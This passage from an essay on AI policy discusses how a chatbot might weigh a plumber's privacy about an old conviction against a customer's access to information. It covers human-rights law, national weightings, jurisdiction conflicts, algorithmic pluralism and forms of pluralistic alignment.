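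The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* notes that the UN's principles on business and human rights direct companies to the International Bill of Rights, which includes the Covenant. This favours the Committee's approach for a global AI system. An AI company also cannot claim a margin for its own weighting, because it lacks a national authority's knowledge of a country and is not accountable to its people. At most it can apply a balance that a national authority has struck.

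The Committee's approach does not supply the weights either. A chatbot that demanded a specific justification for every refusal, but none for any disclosure, would favour the customer from the start. Privacy is also a Covenant right, and the Global Network Initiative observes that similar tests of necessity and proportionality apply to interference with it. In the plumber's case, each side could therefore demand a justification from the other.

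The most defensible policy may combine the two. The Committee's demand for specific reasons could set the outer limits, and national law could decide the cases within them. Britain's rule that many convictions become spent would probably qualify, because it serves an identifiable interest in rehabilitation and has exceptions for sensitive jobs. A law that forbade anyone to mention a minister's conviction for bribery would not qualify, even if the government sincerely invoked local values. The European Court combines deference with supervision in a similar way, but no court would be supervising the company. That lack of review would matter most if the company decided for itself which national laws to ignore.

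A company would also have to decide which country's law its chatbot follows when the user and the person being asked about are in different countries. Suppose a customer in a country with little privacy protection asks about a plumber in Britain. If the chatbot follows the law of the customer's country, anyone who can contact a user abroad, or pretend to be one, can get around the British rule. If it follows British law, the plumber is protected wherever the user is, but under the same approach a corrupt minister could use his own country's laws to hide his record from foreigners.

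Dividing the weighting by country leaves some unequal treatment and does not show that any weighting is right. But it improves review, because citizens can challenge their own country's choice in court or at an election.

### Different weightings for different users

Companies can also divide the weighting within a country. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) defend a condition in which no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunity. They draw on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of "bottlenecks", narrow places people must pass through to reach what they want. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and acts as a strict barrier. Fishkin treats severity and legitimacy separately, so a severe bottleneck can be objectionable even when its criteria are legitimate.

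This is useful in the middle band, where people cannot agree on whether a weighting is justified but may agree on how much damage it does. Suppose the plumber's customers are spread evenly over ten chatbots, and each chatbot has an independent 20% chance of revealing his conviction. On average, a fifth of his customers could learn of it. If all ten shared one weighting, there would be a 20% chance that all his customers could learn of it and an 80% chance that none could.

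Variety among chatbots probably helps the trader if customers ask only one and keep the answer to themselves, because he is likely to keep most of his business. If one customer posts the answer online, variety harms him, because a single disclosure is enough to damage his business. The benefit also depends on the chatbots weighing rights differently, and different brands may share the same weighting.

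*Pluralistic alignment* aims to make AI systems serve people with different values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective that someone selects, or give different answers about as often as a population would. These work differently when a customer asks about the plumber:

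| Form of pluralism | What the chatbot does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Range of answers | Explains the case for revealing old convictions and the case against | It must still either reveal his or not |
| Selected perspective | Reveals it if the customer has chosen a weighting that favours access | The plumber did not choose that weighting |
| Matching a population | Reveals it in 30% of cases if 30% of people would | This is a lottery, with its odds set by opinion |

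Presenting a range of answers works better when the customer already knows about the conviction. If she asks whether to hire him, the chatbot can explain why eighteen honest years might matter more than one theft and why someone might disagree, then leave the decision to her without taking a position. But the chatbot can't use this approach to decide whether to tell her about the conviction, because mentioning it to discuss whether it should be private already discloses it.

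Letting users select the weighting respects their values when only their own interests are at stake. A user may reasonably decide how much of her own medical history a chatbot should remember. In the plumber's case, however, she would be choosing how much his privacy counts against her own curiosity. Users who want his information have good reason to choose the setting that provides it, so the people most eager to get it would decide how well it is protected. Courts do not let one party to a dispute set the weights, and it is hard to see why a chatbot should let its users do so.

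The plumber could have a setting too, as a defender of user choice might point out. He could register a request for privacy, as people in Europe can ask search engines to remove certain results about them. This would give him a say, but someone would still have to decide what happens when his setting conflicts with hers, and a rule that one of them always prevails is itself a weighting.

User choice is easier to defend if users can only add to the plumber's protection. The law, or failing that the company's published policy, would set the minimum. A customer who thinks that old convictions should be forgotten could then tell her chatbot never to mention them. She would be giving up her own access to information, which she is entitled to do. The choice is harder to defend when a landlord makes it before sending a plumber into a tenant's flat, because the landlord would also be risking the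 tenant's safety.
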